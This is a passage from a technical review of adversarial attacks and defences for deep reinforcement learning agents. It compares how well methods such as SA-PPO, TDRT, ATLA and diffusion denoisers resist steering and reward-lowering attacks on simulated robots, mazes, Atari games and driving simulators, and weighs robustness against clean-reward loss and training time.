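The undefended agent was hard to steer on three of the ten tasks. The best attacks on it earned rewards of 566 on window-open, 1,607 on drawer-open (after correction) and 2,043 on door-lock, while policies trained for those tasks earn 4,508, 4,713 and 3,845. A low attack reward on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Excluding them raises all the average attack rewards but does not change their order. With the corrections included, the averages for the remaining seven tasks are 4,017 for no defence, 3,691 for ATLA, 3,198 for PA-ATLA, 3,077 for RAD, 2,204 for WocaR, 1,983 for TDRT and 928 for SA-PPO.

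The published standard deviations measure only how much the results vary between episodes. The ATLA agent's attack rewards on faucet-open average 4,383 with a standard deviation of 449, so with 50 episodes the average is uncertain by only about 60 points. Retraining either the agent or the attacker from a different random start could change that average by far more. The large differences between SA-PPO and adversarial training are unlikely to be due to chance, because they appear on most tasks, but the order of PA-ATLA and RAD could easily change with retraining.

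RAD's place in the ranking is also uncertain because its original code was not public, so Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own version from the description in the RAD paper. A poor result could reflect a difference between the two versions.

They also chose learning rates and similar settings for each arm by its reward without an attack, while they tuned the learned attackers for the highest attack reward. Tuning the attackers this way is sensible because a real attacker would do the same. But since they tuned the defences without an attack, some methods might have resisted better with other settings.

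The results also provide little guidance on RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN, because all the arms were trained with PPO and use continuous actions instead of picking from a short list.

### What the ranking implies for the three views

Yamabe and colleagues' results suggest that steady actions protect against steering. The two methods that penalise unsteady actions throughout an attempt have the lowest average attack rewards, followed by WocaR with its partial smoothing. Strengthening the penalty also lowers the attack reward. SA-PPO achieved this without any information about the attacker's goal.

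The results give more limited support to the view that protecting an agent's reward does not prevent steering. RAD is explicitly designed to protect reward, yet attacks on it still achieved an average attack reward of 2,349, nearly three quarters of the figure without a defense. But every target was the opposite of the arm's own task, so where steering succeeded, RAD must have failed to protect reward too. The results therefore don't include the view's main case, an agent that keeps its reward while being steered.

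The evidence is mixed for the view that an agent must train against the attacks it will face. ATLA and PA-ATLA trained against reward-lowering attackers and, as this view predicts, were easy to steer on most of the tasks where an undefended arm was easy to steer. But SA-PPO and TDRT resisted steering better without training against any learned attacker, so training against a steering attacker is evidently not the only way to resist steering. Whether it would work better than smoothing is unknown, because the comparison does not include an agent trained that way, such as RAT-ATLA.

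It also does not include a reward-lowering attack on the same arms. If the ATLA arms withstood such an attack but could still be steered, that would be strong evidence that protection against untargeted attacks does not extend to targeted ones. However, the arms may be poorly defended against both kinds of attack, since Bai and colleagues report low rewards for their ATLA agents on Meta-World door and faucet tasks.

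Yamabe and colleagues tested smoothing against both targeted and untargeted attacks, but on different robots. They steered simulated walking robots towards a policy trained to minimise the robots' own reward, so this attack was untargeted in its aim. These are the rewards the robots kept under the best attack.

| Robot | No defence | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 850 | 3,318 | 3,206 |
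| HalfCheetah | 160 | 2,826 | 2,981 |
| Hopper | 820 | 1,579 | 1,345 |

Both smoothing methods helped all three robots, although Hopper still lost more than half of its usual reward. This kind of smoothing penalty therefore reduced both the damage from an untargeted attack on the walking robots and the success of targeted attacks on the arms. The test did not include ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR or RAD.

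## The cost in performance without an attack

SA-PPO made the simulated arms hardest to steer, but it also made them noticeably worse at their own tasks. This loss in performance occurs even without an attack, so a defender has to weigh a certain loss against a possible attack.

### Why steadiness can cost reward

Smoothness regularisation does not reduce performance when similar observations require similar actions, but some tasks need a sudden change in action. Suppose a gripper has to move down when it is just above a handle and pull when it touches the handle. The two positions are close enough to be within the attack budget of each other. In each position, the agent picks the right action with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least a half, and earns 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one.

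Its clean reward is then $p$, and the total variation distance between its action distributions in the two positions is $2p-1$. If training keeps that distance at or below $\delta$, then

$$p\le\frac{1+\delta}{2}.$$

An agent that reacts fully earns a reward of 1. With $\delta=0.3$ it can earn at most 0.65, and a perfectly steady agent earns 0.5. An attacker who wants the gripper to keep moving down when it should pull can raise the probability of that mistake from $1-p$ to $p$, a gain of $2p-1$. Reducing the attacker's gain therefore lowers the clean reward by half as much.

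In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can replace any state with any other. The random policy is immune to attack but has a value of 50, half that of the best policy without an attacker.

The loss in performance depends on the size of the budget. If the gripper's two positions were more than twice the budget apart, the agent could be completely steady around each position and still switch actions between them. Long tasks can magnify the loss. An arm that needs ten correct switches in a row succeeds about 90% of the time if each switch has a 99% chance of being correct, but only about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance.

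Some of the cost may be avoidable, because a uniform penalty restricts the agent even when keeping its actions steady does little to stop an attacker. Yamabe and colleagues think this happens late in an episode, so TDRT's penalty shrinks as the episode goes on.

### Clean rewards of the robot arms

The table below gives the clean rewards that Yamabe and colleagues report, listed by the task each arm learned instead of the attacker's task.

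| Arm's own task | PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 4,508 | 4,169 | 4,353 | 4,432 | 2,879 | 4,367 | 4,412 |
| Close window | 4,543 | 4,566 | 4,332 | 4,269 | 3,645 | 4,092 | 4,383 |
| Open drawer | 4,714 | 4,543 | 4,543 | 4,865 | 4,193 | 2,156 | 4,237 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,863 | 4,867 | 4,151 | 4,704 | 4,161 | 4,802 |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 4,756 | 3,716 | 4,737 | 3,323 | 4,304 | 4,740 |
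| Close faucet | 4,754 | 4,742 | 3,767 | 4,713 | 3,756 | 4,380 | 4,630 |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 4,831 | 4,757 | 4,725 | 3,724 | 3,226 | 4,321 |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,608 | 3,634 | 4,480 | 3,482 | 4,094 | 4,468 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,790 | 2,385 | 2,973 | 2,420 | 2,299 | 2,769 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 4,561 | 4,468 | 3,773 | 2,545 | 2,017 | 3,680 |
| Mean | 4,545 | 4,543 | 4,082 | 4,312 | 3,467 | 3,510 | 4,244 |

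Without an attack, arms trained with ATLA earned almost as much reward on average as undefended arms, but attackers could still steer them on most tasks. SA-PPO arms earned 23% less than undefended arms, and TDRT arms about 7% less. WocaR arms earned slightly less than SA-PPO arms and were easier to steer.

Smoothing can't fully explain these losses, because PA-ATLA and RAD have no smoothness penalty in the forms described earlier, and both lost more than a third of the reward for unlocking a door. A few entries may be in the wrong rows. ATLA's two door scores would match the undefended arm's much better if they were swapped, and the same is true, on the whole, of RAD's two drawer scores. These swaps wouldn't change the means.

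### The 28.2% improvement

Yamabe and colleagues report that TDRT improves performance on the original task by 28.2% over SA-PPO, with comparable robustness. TDRT scored higher on all ten tasks, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the averaging method.

The 28.2% is the mean of the percentages for the ten tasks. Two are much higher than the rest, 96.5% for opening the drawer and 82.5% for locking the door. No other exceeds 34%, and the median of all ten is about 13%. Comparing the ten-task means instead, 4,244 against 3,510, gives 21%.

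The claim of comparable robustness is also false for drawer opening, the task with the largest gain. Attackers could steer TDRT's arm on this task but not SA-PPO's. Without this task, the mean improvement is about 21% and the median about 10%.

The results for locking the door favor TDRT much more strongly. The arm trained with TDRT earned a reward of 3,680, close to the undefended arm's 3,845, while SA-PPO's earned 2,017, and the best attacks on the two defended arms were about equally ineffective. The reported gain of 20% for unlocking the door is less certain, because both arms' rewards varied so much between episodes that the difference of 470 points has a standard error of about 290.

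### The drawer that one method could not protect and the other could not open

An attacker can easily make an undefended drawer-opening arm close the drawer instead. Random noise alone did this in 22% of episodes. Yamabe and colleagues trained drawer-opening arms at five strengths of the smoothness penalty, $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | SA-PPO, clean reward | SA-PPO, best attack | TDRT, clean reward | TDRT, best attack |
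|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4,709 | 4,792 | 4,610 | 4,660 |
| 0.1 | 4,129 | 4,809 | 4,398 | 4,592 |
| 0.2 | 2,183 | 5 | 4,442 | 4,890 |
| 0.3 | 2,156 | 4 | 4,237 | 4,860 |
| 0.5 | 1,952 | 4 | 4,184 | 4,592 |

When $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, SA-PPO's arm became impossible to steer but lost almost half of its clean reward. TDRT's arm kept most of its clean reward at every strength, but attackers could always steer it. None of the ten arms was both useful and hard to steer. An SA-PPO arm trained with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.2 might be, but nobody has reported one.

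SA-PPO's arm at 0.2 seems to have learned a poor way of doing the task. If it had opened the drawer properly in about half of its episodes and failed in the rest, the standard deviation of its reward would have been around 2,000. It was 572, so the arm probably did a similar, half-finished job each time. An arm like this may be hard to steer partly because it can no longer do much with a drawer.

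Comparing the methods at the same $\lambda$ is also slightly unfair to SA-PPO, because TDRT's penalty fades over the episode and so adds up to less. If $\gamma=0.99$ and episodes last 500 steps, as they usually do in these tasks, TDRT's weights sum to about a fifth of SA-PPO's, so TDRT at $\lambda=0.5$ applies about as much total penalty as SA-PPO at $\lambda=0.1$. The published sweep covers four tasks.

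| Arm's own task | SA-PPO at 0.1, clean | SA-PPO at 0.1, best attack | TDRT at 0.5, clean | TDRT at 0.5, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 4,324 | 987 | 4,351 | 495 |
| Close window | 4,219 | 253 | 4,313 | 263 |
| Open drawer | 4,129 | 4,809 | 4,184 | 4,592 |
| Close drawer | 4,801 | 823 | 4,839 | 413 |

The clean rewards are now within 100 points of each other on every task, so much of TDRT's advantage in clean reward seems to come from applying less penalty overall. The timing of its penalty still appears to help, because the best attack did only about half as well against TDRT on two of the tasks, which fits the theory behind the method. Timing made little difference for the drawer-opening arm.

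### When regularisation raises clean reward

Smoothing does not always lower clean reward. In Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, Zhang and colleagues found that SA-PPO raised clean reward from 5,271 to between 6,401 and 6,624, depending on how they computed the penalty. With DDPG, a different learning algorithm, the smoothness penalty raised clean reward from 1,487 to at least 2,186 in Ant and from 1,870 to at least 3,318 in Walker2d, a two-legged robot, but lowered it slightly in Hopper. In the Atari game Freeway, SA-DQN scored 30, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN.

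Zhang and colleagues note that Humanoid is usually hard to train, and the DDPG scores for Ant are far below what PPO reaches on the same robot. A penalty that discourages erratic reactions can help the agent learn when ordinary training falls far short of the achievable reward, but it helps less when ordinary training already works well. HalfCheetah is a clear example of this dependence on the baseline.

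| Experiments by | PPO, clean reward | SA-PPO, clean reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 7,117 | 3,632 | 49% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 5,566 | 4,175 | 25% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | 3,680 | 2,963 | 19% |

Without an attack, SA-PPO appears to reduce performance more when the undefended agent is better. The training set-ups differ in other ways too, but a larger attack budget can't explain the pattern, because the smallest loss comes from the experiment with the largest budget. Comparing a defence with a mediocre baseline may understate how much performance is lost by using it.

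RADIAL's effect on clean reward also varied by robot. In the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, it raised clean reward from 3,635 to 5,252 in Walker2d and from 2,741 to 3,738 in Hopper, but lowered it from 5,566 to 4,724 in HalfCheetah. On Atari games, RADIAL-DQN scored about as well as an ordinary DQN.

Tests of RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, suggest that some of the lost reward may matter little beyond the training levels. Agents were trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on the full range. In the game CoinRun, RADIAL lowered the score on the training levels from 8.31 to 7.12, but across the full range the two agents scored 6.66 and 6.65. Fruitbot showed the same pattern. The undefended agents had presumably learned quirks of their training levels that didn't help elsewhere. In the third game, Jumper, RADIAL also scored a little lower across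 the full range, at 3.85 against 4.22.

WocaR appears to reduce performance without an attack much less in its own paper than on the robot arms. Liang and colleagues report clean rewards of 5,596 in Ant, compared with 5,687 for PPO, and 6,032 in HalfCheetah, compared with 7,117 for PPO. The weight WocaR gives to worst-case value controls the trade-off between reward with and without an attack. When they trained agents with 40 different weights, those that earned more under the worst attack generally earned less without one. These results for WocaR and RADIAL show how much performance is lost by protecting against untargeted attacks, not targeted ones.

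Adversarial training can also reduce reward when there is no attack, although ATLA did well on the arms. Zhang and colleagues tried an older version that attacked PPO agents during half of their training steps without a learned attacker. In Hopper, clean reward fell from 3,168 to 174, and the agents were no more robust.

### Noise, certified radius and return

Policy smoothing, which produces the return certificates described earlier, also reduces performance when there is no attack. Adding more noise makes the certificate hold against larger attacks but hides more of the information the agent needs.

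Suppose an agent completes its task 99% of the time with noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.2$, but 80% of the time with $\sigma=1$. Kumar and colleagues' bound then guarantees the following success rates against an attacker with a total budget of $B$ for the episode.

| Noise | No attack | $B=0.2$ | $B=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.2$ | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| $\sigma=1$ | 80% | 74% | 60% |

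The defender must choose the noise before knowing how strong the attacker will be. Preparing for $B=0.6$ lowers this agent's performance by 19 percentage points when there is no attack.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the certified return and the certified radius, which is the largest total change the certificate covers. For agents trained in the usual way on noisy observations, the certified return falls quickly towards zero as the radius grows, and even at a small radius it is well below what the same agent earns without noise.

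CAMP, the training method of Wang and colleagues, eased the trade-off most in a pole-balancing task where the agent sees the last five observations. With $\sigma=0.4$, it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains on Atari games were smaller. CAMP's extra training objective seems to reduce performance only slightly by itself. When Wang and colleagues trained agents without noise, CAMP scored 195.8 out of 200 on the five-observation task, compared with 199.5 for ordinary training, and matched or slightly beat ordinary training on the three other tasks they list.

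*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) also addresses the low clean reward of smoothed agents, by building the noise into training for both DQN and PPO. The resulting agents, S-DQN and S-PPO, had higher clean reward than earlier robust agents, so much of the loss attributed to smoothing may have come from training that did not suit it. They also did better under attack, earning 2.52 and 1.80 times as much as the best earlier smoothed agents under the strongest attack. The paper also introduces an attack designed for smoothed agents, because earlier tests had overestimated their robustness. The reported gains are in the agent's own reward, though, and don't show how easily an attacker could steer S-DQN or S-PPO.

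### Training time

Robust training also takes longer. Yamabe and colleagues timed 3 million training steps on the two window tasks, using the same type of graphics processor for every method.

| Training | Open window | Close window |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| SA-PPO | 3.8 hours | 4.2 hours |
| TDRT | 4.5 hours | 4.6 hours |
| RAD | 4.9 hours | 5.0 hours |
| WocaR | 6.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
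| ATLA | 7.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| PA-ATLA | 8.0 hours | 8.5 hours |

ATLA and PA-ATLA are slow because they train an attacker as well as the arm. The two smoothing methods, which resisted steering best, were also the quickest to train because they only have to compute a penalty.

WocaR's place in this order is less certain. Liang and colleagues measured 2.3 hours for WocaR in Hopper, against 3.0 for SA-PPO and 5.6 for ATLA. For Atari games, they reported about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN.

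A few extra hours of computing matter little for a simulated arm, and the defender needs them only once. For a robot that must learn by moving in the real world, the number of practice steps may matter more. In Hopper, Liang and colleagues trained SA-PPO and WocaR for 2 million steps, while ATLA and PA-ATLA needed 5 million.

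## Stronger attackers and changes outside the trained range

A low attack reward can mean that a defence works or that the attacker was weak. In the main Meta-World comparison, Yamabe and colleagues reduced the risk of relying on a weak attacker by taking the best of six attacks on each arm. Their full results show that a single weak attack would have been misleading.

### One-step attacks

Targeted PGD, which treats every time step separately, reached an attack reward of 1,666 on the undefended window-opening arm, while the best learned attacker reached 4,505. The window ended up closed in 8% of episodes under PGD and in all of them under the learned attacker.

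Some defended arms would have looked much safer than they were. These are the attack rewards for making each window-opening arm close the window.

| Training | Random noise | Targeted PGD | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 |
| ATLA | 1,706 | 2,028 | 4,378 |
| PA-ATLA | 482 | 483 | 4,041 |
| RAD | 511 | 626 | 4,261 |
| WocaR | 480 | 480 | 575 |
| SA-PPO | 478 | 477 | 485 |
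| TDRT | 422 | 409 | 482 |

A tester who used only PGD would have concluded that PA-ATLA is as hard to steer as SA-PPO. On average over all ten tasks, the training methods rank in the same order under PGD as under the best attacks, but the differences between them are much smaller under PGD. RAD and SA-PPO are 437 points apart under PGD and about 1,580 apart under the best attacks.

The speed-limit test gave similar results. For the hopper trained with TDRT, PGD raised the score only from 1,310 to 1,324, while an attacker guided by reward raised it to 2,190.

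PGD often fails because no false observation within the budget produces the target policy's action. Yamabe and colleagues found that a large mismatch remained at several points in an attempt, even after optimisation. A learned attacker doesn't need an exact match. It can accept a poor action now if that brings the arm to a position where it is easier to influence.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of one-step attacks that only lower reward. They also show that an attack's effect depends on where the attacker uses its budget. In their example, a four-wheeled robot driving past hazards still reached its goal when the attacker spread the budget evenly over all the sensor readings. When the attacker concentrated the same budget on readings from straight ahead, the robot ran into hazards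 and never reached the goal.

PGD is not always the weakest attack. On faucet-open, it brought the undefended arm's score to 2,541, well above the 1,448 reached with the better reward-guided attacker. Neither attack opened the faucet in any of the 50 episodes, though, so these scores reflect only partial credit. PGD is still useful as one attack among several, and the stronger ones are practical to run, since training a learned attacker took between 3.6 and 6.2 hours on a single graphics processor.

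### Why imitation attacks can fail to learn

BIA, the attack that learns from recordings, has a different weakness. Its second network, the discriminator, can give it too little guidance. The attacker's reward is $-\ln D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the arm and not from the recordings.

Suppose the arm is easy to influence, and a better attack lowers $D$ from 0.9 to 0.5. The reward rises from 0.11 to 0.69, a clear signal that the attack has improved. If the arm hardly reacts, everything it does looks unlike the recordings, and a better attack might lower $D$ only from 0.999 to 0.998. The reward then rises by 0.001, which is easily lost in the random variation between attempts. A reward function avoids this problem by giving credit for partial progress.

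This would explain why BIA brought the SA-PPO arm to only 21 on window-close while random noise brought it to 478, but Yamabe and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. They also found that BIA gets much worse if the attacker and the discriminator learn at badly matched speeds, so some of the failures may come from poor tuning.

Imitation can also interfere with a robot that is already doing what the attacker wants. In the speed-limit test, a reward-guided attacker can leave the robot alone while it is running well, but BIA keeps adjusting the robot's movements to match the recordings. Yamabe and colleagues think this upsets the robot's stride. Against the TDRT hopper, BIA reached only 1,481.

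However, reward-guided attacks are not always better against robust arms. On handle-press-side, BIA scored 1,888 against the SA-PPO arm, while the better reward-guided attack scored 1,051. A careful test therefore needs both reward-guided attacks and attacks like BIA.

Recordings of easier behaviour might make BIA a better test of robust arms. With recordings from a half-trained policy that scored 3,389 at closing the window, BIA brought the undefended arm to 3,298. A tester could start with recordings close to what a robust arm already does and gradually make them more demanding. Yamabe and colleagues did not try this on defended arms, and on the window-open task, easier recordings helped little even without a defence.

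### Larger attack budgets

All the Meta-World figures so far are for a budget of $\varepsilon=0.3$. Yamabe and colleagues also tested BIA on undefended arms at six budgets from 0.05 to 0.5, using the two window tasks and the two drawer tasks. The attack reward rose with the budget on all four tasks, and on window-close and drawer-close it almost reached the score of a policy trained for the attacker's task.

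At small budgets, the results on those two tasks varied widely, because the attack succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others. Yamabe and colleagues think the outcome depends on the starting position. An attack with a low average reward can therefore still work perfectly from certain positions.

A larger budget doesn't make up for an attack's lack of planning. Yamabe and colleagues raised PGD's budget as high as 10, more than 30 times the usual value, and on some tasks it still did worse than BIA did with a budget of 0.3.

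Much less is known about defended agents when the attacker exceeds the budget they trained for. TDRT is the only defended agent tested across a range of budgets, and only in the speed-limit test. Yamabe and colleagues give no figures for how quickly its protection weakens as the budget grows. For untargeted attacks, Liang and colleagues found that tripling the budget cut the scores of RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN in BankHeist by more than half.

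In theory, the protection from smoothing should weaken gradually as changes to the observation get larger. Suppose no change within $\varepsilon$ moves the agent's action distribution by more than $\delta$ in total variation distance. A change of $3\varepsilon$ can be split into three changes of $\varepsilon$, so it moves the distribution by at most $3\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, the most an attacker can gain in a single time step rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

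This argument holds only if the agent is just as steady at the observations in between. Training applies the penalty only around states the agent visits, and the observations in between may be combinations of sensor readings that never occur in practice. If so, protection could disappear suddenly beyond the trained range.

### Steering agents that see images

Yamabe and colleagues also tested TDRT in MiniGrid, a set of small mazes in which the agent must reach a goal square. As in the speed-limit test, the attacker tried to raise the reward of an agent that had stopped training early. The highest possible reward on the 8×8 grid is about 0.96. PA-AD is the only attack in the table with access to the agent's network.

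| Observation | Training | No attack | SA-RL | BIA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | PPO | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Coordinates | TDRT | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Image | PPO | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Image | TDRT | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

All three attackers steered the undefended agent almost perfectly when it saw its position as coordinates. When it saw an image, SA-RL and BIA, which had no access to its network, reached only about 0.5. PA-AD, which does not have to learn a value for every pixel as they do, reached 0.92 with a budget of 3/255 per pixel. Someone testing with only SA-RL and BIA might have thought the agent was naturally hard to steer.

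TDRT reduced PA-AD's gain over the clean reward from 0.55 to 0.15. Under SA-RL and BIA, the TDRT agent earned less reward than it did without an attack, so these attacks disrupted the agent without steering it. On the 16×16 grid, PA-AD reached 0.94 against PPO and 0.63 against TDRT. Yamabe and colleagues did not test adversarial training on these mazes.

Smoothing was also tested against a reward-lowering attack, using fully trained agents that saw coordinates. On the 8×8 grid, the attack cut the undefended agent's reward from 0.93 to 0.12, while the SA-PPO agent still earned 0.78 and the TDRT agent 0.74. Smoothing therefore helped against both targeted and untargeted attacks in the same maze.

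### Brightness, blur and rotation

A per-pixel attack budget excludes many changes that people would barely notice. Rotating an image by one degree, for example, can greatly change the pixels along the edges of objects. Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) argues that training against small pixel changes makes agents more vulnerable to such natural changes than ordinary training does.

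Korkmaz changed Atari images in six ways without using any information about the agent. The table shows how much of the score each agent lost in BankHeist, where 100% means falling to the lowest possible score. The SA-DQN agent uses double DQN, a variant of DQN.

| Change to the image | SA-DQN | RADIAL | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88.1% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| Compression artefacts | 96.0% | 100% | 98.4% |
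| Blur | 0.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Change of perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures show that robust training gives little protection against most natural changes. They do not show that it makes agents worse, since the undefended agent's score collapsed too and blur barely affected SA-DQN. Korkmaz used settings that had already ruined the undefended agents' scores, so a robust agent could hardly score lower.

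The stronger claim is based on experiments that varied the size of each change. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 almost completely ruined a robust agent's score but barely affected an undefended agent's. Korkmaz's explanation is that pixel attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so an agent trained against them can become more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness.

Such changes may lie outside what the proofs cover, in which case these results don't show that the certificates are wrong. SA-DQN and RADIAL agents for Atari usually train for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. If Korkmaz measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, even a shift of 3.1 is about three times that limit. A shift of 1 would be within the limit and could not change a certified action. But the limit doesn't explain why an ordinary agent could cope with a shift of 20 when a robust one could not.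 If that result holds widely, robust training makes agents worse at handling some changes beyond the limit, and tests within the limit would miss this.

Korkmaz measured only how much score the agent lost, so these were not targeted attacks. A constant brightness shift also gives an attacker little control over which action the agent takes.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) is more relevant to steering because it examines how an agent's sensitivity varies over time. For each moment, Korkmaz calculated how quickly a small change to the image would pull the agent away from its preferred action. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this sensitivity varied much more for SA-DQN than for an undefended agent. An attacker who needs to change only one or two actions could wait until the agent's sensitivity peaks.

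The peaks may be less serious than they look. The published values are standardised and seem to show each agent's sensitivity relative to its own average, so a peak for SA-DQN could still be low in absolute terms. In the results described earlier, all of SA-DQN's actions in Freeway were certified at 1/255, which suggests that an attacker within that budget might gain nothing by waiting for a peak.

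### Removing the attack before the agent acts

A defender can also try to clean up the observation before the agent uses it. Two methods from 2024, DMBP and DP-DQN, do this with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data. DMBP uses recent observations to reconstruct the true state. DP-DQN combines a similar denoiser with a policy trained to be pessimistic about what the true state might be.

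Denoising does not require the defender to know the attacker's goal. One denoiser can also work with many agents without retraining, though it adds computing time before every action. Yamabe and colleagues consider it a complement to smoothing. If a denoiser removed most of a false change, smoothing could cover a smaller range, which should reduce clean reward less. They did not test this combination, or whether denoising prevents steering.

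Denoising works well against ordinary pixel attacks that lower reward. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked the denoising defense DP-DQN in Freeway with PGD, PA-AD and a third method, at budgets of 1/255 and 15/255. DP-DQN still scored between 29.0 and 30.8.

### False images with a different meaning

Sun and colleagues think such attacks fail because they rarely change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, a change of 15/255 to each pixel adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false images. One version, SHIFT-O, bases each false image on what has really happened but might remove a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, builds on its earlier false images, so the agent might see a road on which it has already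 passed the crossing.

Both versions have full access to the agent and its defences and are designed only to lower reward. The table gives the agent's lowest average score under either version, with attacks at every step or at a quarter of steps.

| Agent | Freeway | AirSim driving simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 5.1 |
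| CAR-DQN, a 2024 defence | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 14.6 | 6.2 |

In Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN kept more than half of the undefended agent's usual score and did better than both denoisers. In the driving simulator, none of the defences helped. In Pong, every agent lost by close to the maximum of 21 points.

Keeping the agent's actions steady cannot solve this problem, because the false image may require a different action from the true one. A car should brake for a pedestrian and drive on if the crossing is empty, so training it to do the same in both cases would make it useless. The defender needs a way to detect false images. A single true observation is enough to expose SHIFT-I, and SHIFT-O can make objects vanish abruptly, which a good detector might notice.

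SHIFT-I changed DP-DQN's action at 51% of steps in Freeway, compared with about 3% for PGD at 15/255. That much influence would probably help an attacker who wants to cause a particular behaviour, but Sun and colleagues did not test targeted attacks.

### Attacks coupled over time

A time-coupled attack limits how much the false change may vary from one step to the next, so the error drifts gradually. GRAD, a 2024 method that treats training as a game between the agent and attackers that aim to lower its reward, addresses both coupled and ordinary attacks. Coupling made little difference when Sun and colleagues tested DP-DQN in Freeway, where it scored 28.5 against PA-AD with coupling and 29.0 without.

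Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied time-coupled attacks on simulated robots that have to keep their safety costs low. The attacker tries to raise safety costs as well as lower reward, but does not choose a particular behaviour for the robot. In the Ball-Run task, the attack raised an undefended agent's safety cost from 4.55 to 241.54, while its reward fell by only 7%.

TCRL trains an agent to limit its worst-case safety cost and discourages reward patterns that an attacker could exploit. Xu and colleagues compared a TCRL agent with one trained against a "max-cost" attacker, which picks the false observation with the highest expected safety cost at each step. The table shows safety costs, so lower is better.

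| Task | Max-cost training, max-cost attack | Max-cost training, coupled attack | TCRL, max-cost attack | TCRL, coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

On every task, each method did better than the other under the kind of attack it was designed for. This fits the view that agents mainly resist the attacks they are trained against, although some of the differences are small.

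The coupled attacker had the same budget as the max-cost attacker, so an ideal attacker without the coupling limit could do at least as much harm as the coupled attacker. The max-cost attack was therefore far from the worst case for the agent trained against it on the two Ball tasks. The coupled attack was a weak test of TCRL, whose safety costs were three to four times higher under the max-cost attack. In Car-Run, the TCRL agent earned more reward under the coupled attack (900) than without it (760).
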